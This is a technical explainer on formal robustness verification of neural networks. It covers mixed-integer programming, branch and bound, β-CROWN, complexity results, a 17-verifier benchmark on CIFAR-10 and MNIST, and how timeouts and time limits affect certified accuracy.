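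The relaxation is usually tighter than linear programming because the matrix links neurons to one another, though on m₂ the basic version still gives −0.25. It is slow because the matrix is large, with about a million entries for a network of 1,000 neurons. SDP-FO, the solver that Wang and colleagues compared with their own, took two to three hours on a GPU for one rival class and more than 20 hours for an image. According to the SDP-FO paper, the solver certified 43.4% on the MNIST network where CROWN had certified 1.0%.

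### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming, the method that Tjeng and colleagues used, describes the network exactly. The on/off variable δ for each unstable neuron comes with four constraints:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ u·δ, z ≤ x − l·(1 − δ).

The constraints force z = 0 when δ = 0 and z = x when δ = 1. For m₁, the solver minimizes the margin in two cases, 0.5 − x when x ≤ 0 and 0.5 + x when x ≥ 0, and the minimum is 0.5 in both.

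If δ could take fractional values, the four constraints would again describe the triangle from linear programming. General-purpose solvers start with this fractional version, then fix one δ after another to 0 or 1, solving again each time. Tight bounds l and u save many of these rounds. Li and colleagues report that this approach works on medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks trained to be easy to verify, but that ordinary and adversarially trained networks remain hard to verify this way, even on MNIST.

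### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines a cheap lower limit with splitting. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier complete verifiers, including Reluplex, are special cases of it. In outline, the procedure for one rival class is:

```
verify(network, box, time limit)
    open = [the whole box, with no splits]
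    while open is not empty:
        if the time limit has passed:
            return TIMEOUT
        remove a subproblem S from open
        b, x = a lower limit on the margin over S,
               and the input at which that limit is reached
        if x is in the box and its true margin is 0 or less:
            return COUNTEREXAMPLE x
        if b > 0, or no input satisfies the conditions of S:
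            continue                      (S is finished)
        choose an unstable ReLU r in S
        add to open:  S with the input of r at least 0
                      S with the input of r at most 0
    return PROVED
```

If a subproblem has no unstable ReLU left, the network is linear on it, and linear programming gives the exact minimum. The procedure therefore always finishes, given enough time.

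On m₁ with slope 0, the first lower limit is −0.5, reached at x = 1. The true margin there is 1.5, so x = 1 is not a counterexample and the verifier splits the neuron. The margin is 0.5 + x for x ≥ 0 and 0.5 − x for x ≤ 0. Its minimum is 0.5 on both halves, so the proof is complete after three subproblems. On m₂, splitting the first neuron at zero also makes the second one stable if the verifier recomputes the ranges. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that verifiers tighten ranges after splitting because this slows the growth of the search tree.

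A verifier can also split the input box into smaller boxes. This works well for a network with five inputs, such as an aircraft controller, but not for one that takes an image with 3,072 pixel values. Halving every range once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so image verifiers split neurons instead.

Splitting neurons causes a problem for linear bounds, as m₁ also shows. In one half of the split, x ≥ 0, so the verifier replaces the ReLU with x, which leaves 0.5 + x. But the last step still minimizes over the original box, where x can be −1, and gives −0.5. The other half also gives −0.5, and no neuron is left to split. With m₁ one could shorten the box, but in a real network the condition concerns a hidden neuron and cuts through the box at an angle. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with ordinary linear bounds is incomplete for this reason. Their verifier switched to linear programming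 when its list of open subproblems reached 12,000 or further splitting stopped helping.

Wang and colleagues solved the problem within the linear bounds with β-CROWN, which subtracts a multiple of the split condition from the margin. For the half where x ≥ 0, the margin 0.5 + x becomes 0.5 + x − βx, with β ≥ 0. This expression cannot exceed the margin where x ≥ 0, so its minimum over the whole box is a valid lower limit for that half. With β = 1, the limit is 0.5. The verifier optimises every β together with the slopes by gradient ascent. If two splits contradict each other, the limit grows indefinitely, which shows that the subproblem contains no inputs.

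SDP-FO certified 43.4% of images on one MNIST network but needed over 20 hours per image. On the same network, β-CROWN with branch and bound certified 70.5% in an average of 21 seconds per image. Unlike CROWN, β-CROWN with branch and bound keeps improving its lower limit as long as it runs.

### The exponential worst case

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. A verifier normally checks only a tiny fraction of the combinations, because it doesn't need to split stable neurons or subproblems whose lower limit is already positive. Li and colleagues report that complete verifiers can handle about 10,000 neurons in ordinary networks and, within several minutes, 100,000 in networks trained to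 be easy to verify.

Katz and colleagues argued that verification is NP-complete, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in both halves of the proof. The first half has to show that, given a suitable hint, one can quickly confirm that a counterexample exists. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the hint but did not show that it can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of active ReLUs. Fixing that list makes the network linear, so linear programming can find a counterexample in polynomial time.

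The second half shows that a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. An input of 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or c" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the clauses, and an input that gives the full total is a solution to the formula. Inputs such as 0.5 would spoil the construction, because they stand for neither true nor false. Two more ReLUs can exclude them: ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1.

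Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is below a fixed limit, which fits the practical experience that unstable neurons are what make verification slow.

Running the network once is enough to check a given counterexample, but no known form of proof stays short for every robust image. A verifier can therefore finish early if it happens to find a counterexample, but to prove robustness it has to cover the whole box.

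Some more precise estimates of the difficulty rest on an assumption that has since been refuted. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) derived a minimum running time from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which assumes that 3-SAT needs exponential time. Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis that month with a computer-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. NP-completeness does not depend on the hypothesis, and the refutation has not helped verifiers in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

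### Why running times differ so much

Xu and colleagues measured how long their verifier took on one CIFAR-10 network. For each instance, the verifier had to determine whether changing an image within a given radius could make the network assign it to one particular wrong class. The instances were divided into three groups by how an older verifier had performed on them, and the time limit was one hour.

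| Group | Average time | Average number of branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12 s | 2,589 | 0% |
| Medium | 42 s | 9,233 | 0% |
| Hard | 634 s | 96,755 | 13% |

The average time differs by a factor of more than 50 across the three rows, even though the network is the same. Differences between single instances must be even larger, since the hard group includes some that ran for the full hour.

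Small differences in the starting limit can lead to very large differences in running time, because each level of splitting can double the number of subproblems. Suppose that each level raises the lowest limit by 0.05. An image that starts at −0.1 then needs three levels to get above zero, which puts eight subproblems at the bottom of the tree. One that starts at −1 needs 21 levels, or about two million subproblems. At 2,000 subproblems per second, the first takes a few milliseconds and the second over a quarter of an hour. An image that starts at −1.5 needs ten more levels and would take nearly two weeks. Real trees are less regular and the gain per level varies, but the same effect can occur.

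The starting limit depends on the image, the radius ε and the network. Bunel and colleagues built a set of instances with different radii on the same network and found that difficulty depended on ε as well as on network size. Wang and colleagues' results show that a larger network is not always slower to verify. On a network called Base, their verifier needed 118 seconds and about 208,000 branches on average. On a deeper network, with its own images and radii, it needed 6 seconds and 41 branches.

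A few timeouts can account for most of the average runtime. On Base, Wang and colleagues' verifier settled more than 90% of the instances within ten seconds, but the average was 118 seconds because 3% ran for the full hour. If each of those counts as 3,600 seconds, they account for 108 of the 118 seconds, and the other 97% took about ten seconds on average.

### What a current tool does with its seconds

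α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, combines most of these methods. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) describes it as a function with four inputs: a network, a box, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. It returns "true", "false" or "unknown". On an image classifier, a typical run goes through these stages.

1. **Attack.** The tool runs PGD first, because a counterexample settles the instance and usually takes little time to find. In some of their comparisons, Wang and colleagues left out every image that a 200-step PGD attack had broken.
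2. **Cheap bounds.** It computes linear bounds for all rival classes, then optimises the slopes. Rival classes with a positive limit need no more work.
3. **Exact methods on small networks.** If the network is small enough, the tool can use mixed-integer programming. For some small MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget on computing tighter ranges for hidden neurons this way, before any splitting.
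4. **Splitting on a GPU.** The remaining time goes to branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues note that the tool now also adds cutting planes, extra linear constraints that tighten the limits during the search.

The last stage benefits most from the hardware. Xu and colleagues' verifier split 200 to 400 subproblems at a time. A GPU can now process tens of thousands at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on using the tool for control systems. By Wang and colleagues' figures for Base, an older verifier that solved a linear program for each subproblem averaged 1,021 branches in 2,368 seconds, or one every 2.3 seconds, while β-CROWN processed about 1,760 per second. Average time fell only twentyfold, partly because the one-hour limit cut off the older verifier on 36% of the instances and so lowered its average.

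A fast verifier still makes little progress if it splits the wrong neurons. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls a good choice essential because some splits raise the limit far more than others. Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on Base with two selection rules. BaBSR uses a quick formula to estimate the improvement from each possible split. Filtered Smart Branching takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes actual bounds for them and chooses the best. Compared with BaBSR, it reduced the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the timeouts from 6% to 3%.

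A verifier must also decide which open subproblem to examine next. Ordinary branch and bound takes them in the order in which they arose. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, give each one a score for how likely it is to contain a counterexample:

λ · (number of splits so far / number of ReLUs) + (1 − λ) · (its limit / the lowest limit),

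where λ sets the weight of the two parts. After many splits the bounds are tighter, so a limit that is still negative is more likely to mean a real counterexample. A limit far below zero points the same way.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea in a verifier named Oliva. In a small example, the first split produces two subproblems with limits of −2 and −1.8. Ordinary branch and bound splits both and finds a counterexample after seven bound calculations, while Oliva splits only the one at −2 and finds it after five. A second version of Oliva sometimes picks a less promising subproblem, more often early in the search, in case the scores are misleading. Across 690 instances, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing verifiers on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10.

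These are the largest speed-ups, and the gains came mainly from instances that had a counterexample. If an image is robust, the verifier must finish every subproblem regardless of their order. Within a fixed time, a better order can find counterexamples that PGD missed and so lower the upper limit on robust accuracy, but it does little to raise certified accuracy. Tighter bounds and better choices of which neuron to split can improve both.

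## Twenty approaches compared at 60 seconds per image

Researchers usually test a new verifier on networks and time limits they choose themselves, so published scores are hard to compare. Li and colleagues ran existing verifiers on the same networks, images and machine, with 60 seconds for each image. They count more than twenty approaches, including probabilistic verifiers and training methods, but the deterministic comparison covers 17 verifiers.

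The training method made more difference than the choice of verifier. On networks trained only to resist attacks, the best of the 17 verifiers proved at most 8% of the images robust, except on the smallest network, while PGD accuracy was between 19% and 41%. On networks trained to be easy to verify, the best verifier always came within four percentage points of PGD accuracy.

### Networks, images and machine

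The benchmark uses seven network designs for CIFAR-10, three fully connected (FCNN) and four convolutional (CNN). The sizes below come from *Deterministic Verification Approaches (for DNNs)*, the project's results page, which also gives running times and further experiments.

| Network | Layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| FCNN-A | 3 fully connected | 50 |
| FCNN-B | 4 fully connected | 310 |
| FCNN-C | 8 fully connected | 7,178 |
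| CNN-A | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 6,254 |
| CNN-B | 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 31,242 |
| CNN-C | 4 convolutional, 3 fully connected | 62,474 |
| CNN-D | 5 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 229,898 |

Li and colleagues trained each design twice for a radius of 8/255, once with adversarial training and once with certified training, which gave 14 networks. In adversarial training, PGD alters the training images to raise the loss, and the network learns to classify the altered images correctly. In certified training, a verifier computes bounds at every training step, and the training minimises the worst loss those bounds allow. The certified training method used here, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the final margin. The same combination is also one of the 17 verifiers.

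All verifiers ran on the same 100 randomly drawn test images, again at ε = 8/255. The machine had a 24-core Intel Xeon processor and one Nvidia T4 graphics card. With 60 seconds per image, one verifier could finish all 14 networks in about a day. An image counted as not robust if the verifier had not proved it robust within 60 seconds, whatever the reason. The PGD attack took 100 steps of size ε/50 from a random start and needed less than 0.7 seconds per image.

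### The results

The next two tables give certified accuracy for some of the verifiers. With 100 images, each percentage point is one image. AI² is an early verifier that Li and colleagues class as complete, with branch and bound. K-ReLU is a multi-neuron relaxation. The semidefinite row covers two verifiers with identical scores.

Adversarial training:

| Verifier | FCNN-A | FCNN-B | FCNN-C | CNN-A | CNN-B | CNN-C | CNN-D |
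|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming | 19% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AI² | 19% | 7% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| K-ReLU | 15% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear programming | 15% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CROWN | 15% | 6% | 0% | 8% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Intervals | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
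| *PGD accuracy* | 22% | 23% | 19% | 34% | 33% | 36% | 41% |
| *Accuracy on unaltered images* | 33% | 37% | 26% | 44% | 53% | 52% | 66% |

Certified training:

| Verifier | FCNN-A | FCNN-B | FCNN-C | CNN-A | CNN-B | CNN-C | CNN-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming | 27% | 25% | 0% | 34% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| AI² | 27% | 23% | 22% | 34% | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| K-ReLU | 27% | 23% | 0% | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
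| Linear programming | 27% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CROWN | 27% | 20% | 22% | 33% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 27% | 22% | 28% | 34% | 31% | 32% | 25% |
| Intervals | 27% | 25% | 30% | 34% | 35% | 38% | 28% |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *PGD accuracy* | 28% | 26% | 34% | 34% | 39% | 40% | 31% |
| *Accuracy on unaltered images* | 31% | 30% | 39% | 46% | 48% | 46% | 46% |

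No verifier left out of these tables beat the best one listed on any network. Certified accuracy never exceeds PGD accuracy, which is its upper limit. On CNN-A with certified training, the two are equal, so the robust accuracy on these 100 images is exactly 34%.

### Small networks

On the smallest network with adversarial training, the two complete verifiers certified 19% of images and the best incomplete ones 15%. PGD accuracy was 22%, so three images withstood the attack but were not certified. The mixed-integer solver averaged 3.34 seconds per image on the 33 images the network classified correctly, or 110 seconds in total, so at most one image can have used its full 60 seconds. On at least two of the three, the solver therefore finished early without a proof, which for an exact method normally means that a counterexample exists and PGD missed it.

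On the network with certified training, the solver needed only about 29 seconds for all 31 correctly classified images, so none timed out. Robust accuracy on the sample was 27%, and PGD had missed one counterexample. Twelve of the 17 verifiers reached the same 27%, some in under 0.01 seconds per image. The network is so small and easy to verify that testing on it hardly distinguishes the methods.

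Exact methods quickly lose their advantage on networks whose training does not make verification easier. On the adversarially trained FCNN-B, which has only 310 neurons, the mixed-integer solver averaged 59.44 seconds per image and verified only one, while CROWN verified six at about 0.01 seconds per image. On CNN-B with certified training, a network a hundred times larger, the same solver certified 36% of images, compared with 35% for interval bounds and a PGD accuracy of 39%. The number of neurons is therefore a poor predictor of whether an exact method can verify a network. The solver needs an on/off variable only for each unstable neuron, and certified training probably leaves few of them.

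### Medium networks

Li and colleagues conclude that linear relaxations usually perform best on larger networks, because complete verifiers are too slow and other methods too loose. The evidence for this is thin at 8/255. On CNN-A with adversarial training, CROWN certified 8%, the same as AI². On CNN-B, CROWN and the closely related DeepPoly each certified one image, and the other verifiers certified none.

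CROWN took 0.03 seconds per image to reach its 8% on CNN-A, while AI² took 49 seconds, more than a thousand times as long.

The advantage is clearer at smaller radii and in the MNIST experiments. For MNIST, Li and colleagues adapted the same seven designs and used radii of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3, on a slightly slower machine. On CNN-A with adversarial training at 0.1, CROWN certified 32% of the images, AI² 6%, K-ReLU 3% and mixed-integer programming none. On the CIFAR-10 version of CNN-C, trained and tested at 2/255, two linear methods, Fast-Lin and WK, certified 13%, and the other 15 verifiers certified nothing.

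Linear bounds were the best available method in these cases, but they were still weak. PGD accuracy was 94% on the MNIST network and 49% on the CIFAR-10 network.

### Intervals and the networks trained for them

The interval verifier certified no images on any of the seven networks when they had adversarial training. When they had certified training, it had the best score, alone or tied, on six of the seven and was one image behind on CNN-B. On CNN-D it certified 28% of images in 0.01 seconds each, where the upper limit from PGD was 31%. CROWN-IBP certified 25%, WK 5%, and the other 14 verifiers none.

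It may seem odd that intervals beat CROWN by 35% to 20% on CNN-B, since linear bounds keep information that intervals throw away. Linear bounds are usually tighter, but not always. Consider

m(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.5.

Interval bounds give a range of 0 to 1.5 for ReLU(x), and so an exact lower limit of 0.5 on m. CROWN uses the lower line that leaves the smaller area. Here that line has slope 1, so CROWN replaces ReLU(x) with x and gets a limit of −0.5 at x = −1. A slope of 0 would have given 0.5, but CROWN fixes its slopes in advance. Certified training with intervals favours networks on which intervals lose little precision, but it does not make CROWN's choice of slopes suit the network equally well.

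Li and colleagues conclude from this that a network from certified training should be checked with the verifier it was trained for. This dependence on the verifier also limits how well the scores measure the networks' robustness. With adversarial training, CNN-D classifies 66% of the unaltered images correctly, and its robust accuracy on the sample is between 0% and 41%. With certified training, it classifies 46% correctly, and its robust accuracy is between 28% and 31%. The second network has the better guarantee, but it is unknown which of the two is more robust.

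### What a zero can mean

Of the 238 scores in the full comparison (17 verifiers on 14 networks), 144 are zero. A verifier scores zero if, for every image, either its bounds are too loose or it runs out of time. Only the running time can help to tell these failures apart.

In 97 of the 144 cases, the average running time was 60.00 seconds, so the verifier ran out of time on essentially every image. In 30 cases, the average was below one second, so the cause was loose bounds rather than the time limit. The other 17 cases fall in between and probably involve both causes.

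Three verifiers scored zero on all 14 networks. Op-Norm bounds how much each layer can stretch a change to its input and multiplies these bounds together. It finished within 0.03 seconds on every network except CNN-D, so it scored zero because its final bound was too loose. The two semidefinite verifiers timed out on every network, even the one with 50 neurons. Their matrix has a row and a column for every pixel value and every hidden neuron, so with 3,072 pixel values it has nearly ten million entries even for that small network. Their zeros therefore don't show how tight semidefinite bounds are.

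FCNN-C with adversarial training shows the different causes side by side. All 17 verifiers scored zero on it:

| Verifier | Average time per image | Likely cause of the zero |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | under 0.01 s | Loose bounds |
| CROWN | 0.07 s | Loose bounds |
| Fast-Lin | 1.44 s | Loose bounds |
| CNN-Cert (linear bounds) | 10.94 s | Mostly loose bounds |
| DeepPoly | 60.00 s | Time |
| Mixed-integer programming | 60.00 s | Time |

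More time would have affected DeepPoly and the mixed-integer solver differently. DeepPoly computes nearly the same bounds as CROWN, which finished without proving anything, so DeepPoly would almost certainly have proved nothing either. The mixed-integer solver could in principle have settled every image, but nobody knows how long that would have taken. A timeout therefore shows that a verifier was too slow for the limit, but not that a longer limit would have raised its score.

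A recorded time of 60 seconds may mean that the program ran out of memory on the graphics card, in which case a longer time limit would not have helped. CROWN took 0.33 seconds per image on CNN-B with adversarial training and 60.00 seconds on CNN-C, which has twice as many neurons. If computation grows with the cube of the layer width, the time should have risen to only about three seconds.

### Methods and programs

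Li and colleagues wrote their own code for four of the verifiers and took the other 13 from five public code collections. The benchmark therefore compares particular programs, which can be better or worse than the methods they are based on.

CROWN and DeepPoly show this clearly because the two methods are so similar. At 8/255, their scores were the same wherever both programs had enough time. On FCNN-C with certified training, trained and tested at 2/255, CROWN certified 32% in 0.04 seconds per image, while DeepPoly certified 17% in an average of 41.60 seconds. But on CNN-C at 8/255, DeepPoly certified 7% just before the time limit, and CROWN certified nothing. In both cases, the gap in scores doesn't reflect a difference between the mathematical methods.

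With the same ranges for the hidden neurons, linear programming's bound can never be looser than CROWN's. Yet on the smallest MNIST network with adversarial training at 0.1, linear programming certified 8% and CROWN 47%. Linear programming took only 0.43 seconds per image, so the 60-second limit did not cause the gap. Its code most likely started from wider ranges, so the 8% reflects those ranges more than the method itself.

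### Other radii and MNIST

MNIST showed the same general pattern, with larger gaps. At 0.3, the largest network with adversarial training kept a PGD accuracy of 92%, while all 17 verifiers certified 0%. With certified training, intervals certified 89% and PGD accuracy was 94%.

At this radius, PGD accuracy on FCNN-A with adversarial training was 19%, while both complete verifiers certified 6%. The mixed-integer solver took about 47 seconds in total for the 75 correctly classified images, so it cannot have reached the 60-second limit on any of them. If it ended each run with a correct answer, robust accuracy was 6%, 13 points below the upper limit, because PGD missed counterexamples for 13 of the 69 vulnerable images. FCNN-A has only 50 neurons, and for the larger networks there are no exact answers for comparison, so the benchmark does not show how many counterexamples PGD missed on them.

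By contrast, linear bounds do well at very small radii, even on networks that were not trained for robustness, because few neurons are unstable in such a small box. *Deterministic Verification Approaches (for DNNs)* also tests CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training at a radius of 0.5/255. CROWN certified 51% on FCNN-C, where PGD accuracy was 53%, and both figures were 51% on CNN-A. This result has little practical value, because half a colour step is too small to change any pixel value in an ordinary 8-bit image.

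The results page also gives PGD accuracy on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, but these figures do not match those from the 100-image sample. On CNN-A with certified training, PGD broke 12 of the 46 correctly classified images in the sample, about a quarter. On the whole test set, it lowered accuracy only from 40.51% to 39.93%, breaking about one in 70 correctly classified images. This difference is too large to be due to chance in sampling. The attack on the whole test set was probably weaker or had different settings, so the figures from the sample are the ones to compare with certified accuracy.

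### The average certified radius

Certified accuracy is measured at one chosen radius, so a verifier that can barely prove an image robust at that radius gets the same credit as one that could prove it robust at a much larger radius. Li and colleagues therefore also measured the average certified radius, which is the largest radius a verifier can prove for each image, averaged over the images.

A verifier's score for an image is the largest radius it proves during a binary search. Since robustness in a large box implies robustness in the smaller boxes inside it, each proof or failure rules out part of the remaining range. The search starts with the range from 0 to 0.5 and tests the midpoint, 0.25. It continues in the upper half if the verifier succeeds and in the lower half if it fails. It stops at a precision of 0.01 on MNIST or 0.001 on CIFAR-10, or after 120 seconds in total. PGD again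 supplies an upper limit, which here is the smallest radius at which it found a counterexample.

On the smallest CIFAR-10 network, with adversarial training at 2/255, seven of the verifiers below have the same certified accuracy but quite different average radii.

| Verifier | Certified accuracy at 2/255 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming | 35% | 6.4/255 |
| AI² | 35% | 6.0/255 |
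| K-ReLU | 35% | 5.2/255 |
| CROWN | 35% | 5.0/255 |
| Linear programming | 35% | 4.9/255 |
| Fast-Lin | 35% | 4.7/255 |
| WK | 35% | 3.9/255 |
| *Upper limit from PGD* | 36% | 7.9/255 |

Verification at 2/255 was too easy to separate these verifiers. The two complete verifiers rank first by average radius, as expected on a network with 50 neurons.

On larger networks, the measure understates what slow verifiers can certify, because each image requires several proofs within 120 seconds and the search begins with the largest radii. On FCNN-B for MNIST, with ordinary training, mixed-integer programming certified 84% of the images at a radius of 0.02, in 12.67 seconds on average. Its average certified radius should be at least 0.84 × 0.02, or about 0.017, but the recorded value is 0.000. The solver evidently spent its 120 seconds on radii such as 0.25 and 0.125 and never reached one that it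 could prove. A search that started with small radii would have counted those proofs.

The choice of measure can also change which verifier appears better. On CNN-B with certified training, mixed-integer programming beat intervals by one image in certified accuracy at 8/255, but its average certified radius was 1.3/255, compared with 18.8/255 for intervals. Intervals finish the whole search in less than a tenth of a second, so the 120-second limit never affects them.

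### How the benchmark has aged

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) call the comparison outdated in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods. They point out that the comparison's best certified accuracies were 89% on MNIST at 0.3 and 51% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while newer training methods had exceeded 93% and 62%. Their own best results are 93.95% and 64.41%.

This criticism concerns the networks more than the verifiers. Verifiers must be compared on the same networks, but those networks need not be the best available. Progress has also been uneven. At 8/255, Mao and colleagues reached a best certified accuracy of 35.41% on the full CIFAR-10 test set. Intervals had already certified 38% on CNN-C in the older benchmark, although its sample of 100 images is too small to tell which figure is higher.

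The list of verifiers has aged more. The version published in 2023 describes α,β-CROWN as the winner of the 2021 and 2022 competitions and reports that branch and bound can handle suitably trained networks with up to 100,000 neurons. However, its results table is unchanged from an earlier version and includes neither α,β-CROWN nor any other branch-and-bound tool of its generation. Li and colleagues recommend recent branch-and-bound and multi-neuron verifiers for small and medium networks with ordinary or adversarial training. They could not have based that advice on their own measurements, which include no recent branch-and-bound tool and only one multi-neuron verifier, K-ReLU, which certified nothing on any adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network larger than FCNN-B.

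The finding about medium networks is therefore the most likely to have changed. β-CROWN with branch and bound proved most images robust on an MNIST network where CROWN had proved almost none, so complete methods would probably score much higher in a new comparison on networks the size of CNN-A.

Newer tools have made less difference for large, adversarially trained networks. Mao and colleagues used MN-BaB, a more recent branch-and-bound verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, almost 17 times that of the older benchmark. On an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it certified none of the first ten images. That alone is weak evidence, since accuracy under AutoAttack was only 35.93% and perhaps three or four of the ten were robust. But MN-BaB also certified none of the first ten images on MNIST at 0.1, where accuracy under attack was 98.97% and nearly all ten must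 have survived the attack.

Repeating the original comparison has become difficult too. *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis* (2024) describes an attempt to check its results with VeriGauge, the toolkit that Li and colleagues released. Some of the software VeriGauge depends on was outdated or no longer available, and other parts conflicted with each other or the graphics driver. Only some experiments ran, and their results differed slightly from the originals. The attempt could not reproduce key findings on what the paper calls the "empirical robust accuracy" of the verification methods.

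## Why a timeout counts as not verified, and how the limit is chosen

When a verifier reaches the time limit without producing a proof or a counterexample, Li and colleagues count the image as not verified. This rule can be justified for any time limit, but the choice of limit is harder to justify, and it can determine which of two verifiers scores higher.

### What the rule guarantees

With a limit of t seconds, certified accuracy is

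C(t) = (images proved robust within t seconds) / (all test images).

A proof is valid however long the verifier took to find it, so C(t) never exceeds robust accuracy. A longer run keeps the proofs already found and may add more, so C(t) never decreases as t grows. A short time limit therefore gives a looser but still valid lower bound on robust accuracy.

Counting every undecided image as robust would give an upper limit instead, as PGD accuracy does with the images that survive the attack.

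Li and colleagues count a timeout as "not verified" in their description of the experiment but as "non-robust" in the caption of their results table. These terms don't mean the same thing. The scores are the same either way, but taken literally, the caption leads to a contradiction, because the semidefinite verifiers timed out on some images that other verifiers proved robust.

The mix-up may come from their formal definition, in which a verifier returns only "true" or "false". "False" covers both an image with a counterexample and an image the verifier failed to certify.

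### Two tools on 100 images

A benchmark's results can depend heavily on how it counts undecided images. For example, a network classifies all 100 images correctly, and two tools try to verify them.

Tool A is a fast incomplete verifier that proves 40 images robust in one second each. Its bounds are too loose to verify the other 60, and more time would not help.

Tool B is a complete verifier. Within 60 seconds per image it proves 38 images robust and finds counterexamples for 30, taking 20 seconds on average for these 68. Within 600 seconds it proves 55 robust and finds no further counterexamples.

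| Measure | Tool A | Tool B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy, 60 s limit | 40% | 38% | A |
| Certified accuracy, 600 s limit | 40% | 55% | B |
| Proved share of decided images, 60 s limit | 100% | 56% | A |
| Average time, 60 s for each undecided image | 36.4 s | 32.8 s | B |
| Average time, 120 s for each undecided image | 72.4 s | 52.0 s | B |

The third row drops undecided images from the denominator, so unknown results don't count against a tool. B scores 38/68, or 56%, while A scores 100% because it never finds a counterexample. B could also score 100% by turning off its search for counterexamples and reporting only proofs. A tool that proved only the easiest image and stopped immediately on the other 99 would score 100% too.

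The resulting percentages are also no longer lower limits on robust accuracy. B's 30 counterexamples show that robust accuracy is at most 70%, so A's 100% is too high by at least 30 points.

Dropping undecided images could bias the estimate of robust accuracy, because there is little reason to expect them to resemble the decided ones. An attack usually finds the easy counterexamples within seconds, so the remaining images may be robust more often than the rest, and dropping them would make the estimate too low. In the example, all 17 images that B decided between 60 and 600 seconds were robust, compared with 56% of those it decided in the first 60 seconds. If the attack is weak, the undecided images could instead be vulnerable more often, and dropping them would make the estimate too high.

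### The case for one fixed limit

A time limit is unavoidable because a complete verifier can take exponentially long on a single image. Any limit would solve this problem, even a different one for each image.

A fixed limit also lets researchers calculate the maximum running time before they start, which for Li and colleagues was about a day for each verifier. They report that running about 20 approaches in all settings took around two and a half months, and that they didn't test longer limits because of the time and energy required. This is probably the strongest practical argument for a short limit, since with a limit of 600 seconds the experiments could have taken up to ten times as long, about two years.

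Giving every tool the same number of seconds also prevents a researcher from running a favoured tool for an hour and its competitors for a minute. However, the comparison is fair only if the hardware suits all the tools equally well.

Li and colleagues say they count timeouts as not verified "to favor efficient and practical verification approaches". The rule does this only roughly. A proof that takes 59 seconds counts as much as one that takes a hundredth of a second, so Tool A would still score 40% if it were 50 times slower. A proof that would have taken 61 seconds doesn't count at all.

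The practical time limit also depends on the purpose. Someone who checks a network once before installing it in a vehicle can wait longer than someone who compares hundreds of networks during development. In their advice to users, Li and colleagues treat one day per input as feasible, which is 1,440 times the limit in their benchmark.

### Where a limit comes from

Li and colleagues describe their limit of 60 seconds per image as in line with common practice, because the 2021 verification competition had a limit of six hours, which they extended to a day to cover several networks. Their limit per network is stricter than the competition's, since 100 images at 60 seconds each take at most 1 hour and 40 minutes, whereas six hours would have allowed 216 seconds per image.

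Organisers of theorem-proving competitions use the same kind of calculation. TPTP, a project that maintains test problems for automated theorem provers, gives this formula:

time limit = (number of machines × time available) / (number of systems × minimum number of problems).

For one verifier tested on 1,400 images in one day on one machine, the formula gives 61.7 seconds, almost exactly the limit that Li and colleagues chose. A limit calculated this way depends on the budget and not on how long the systems need. To avoid very short limits, TPTP requires at least 120 seconds when each problem has its own limit.

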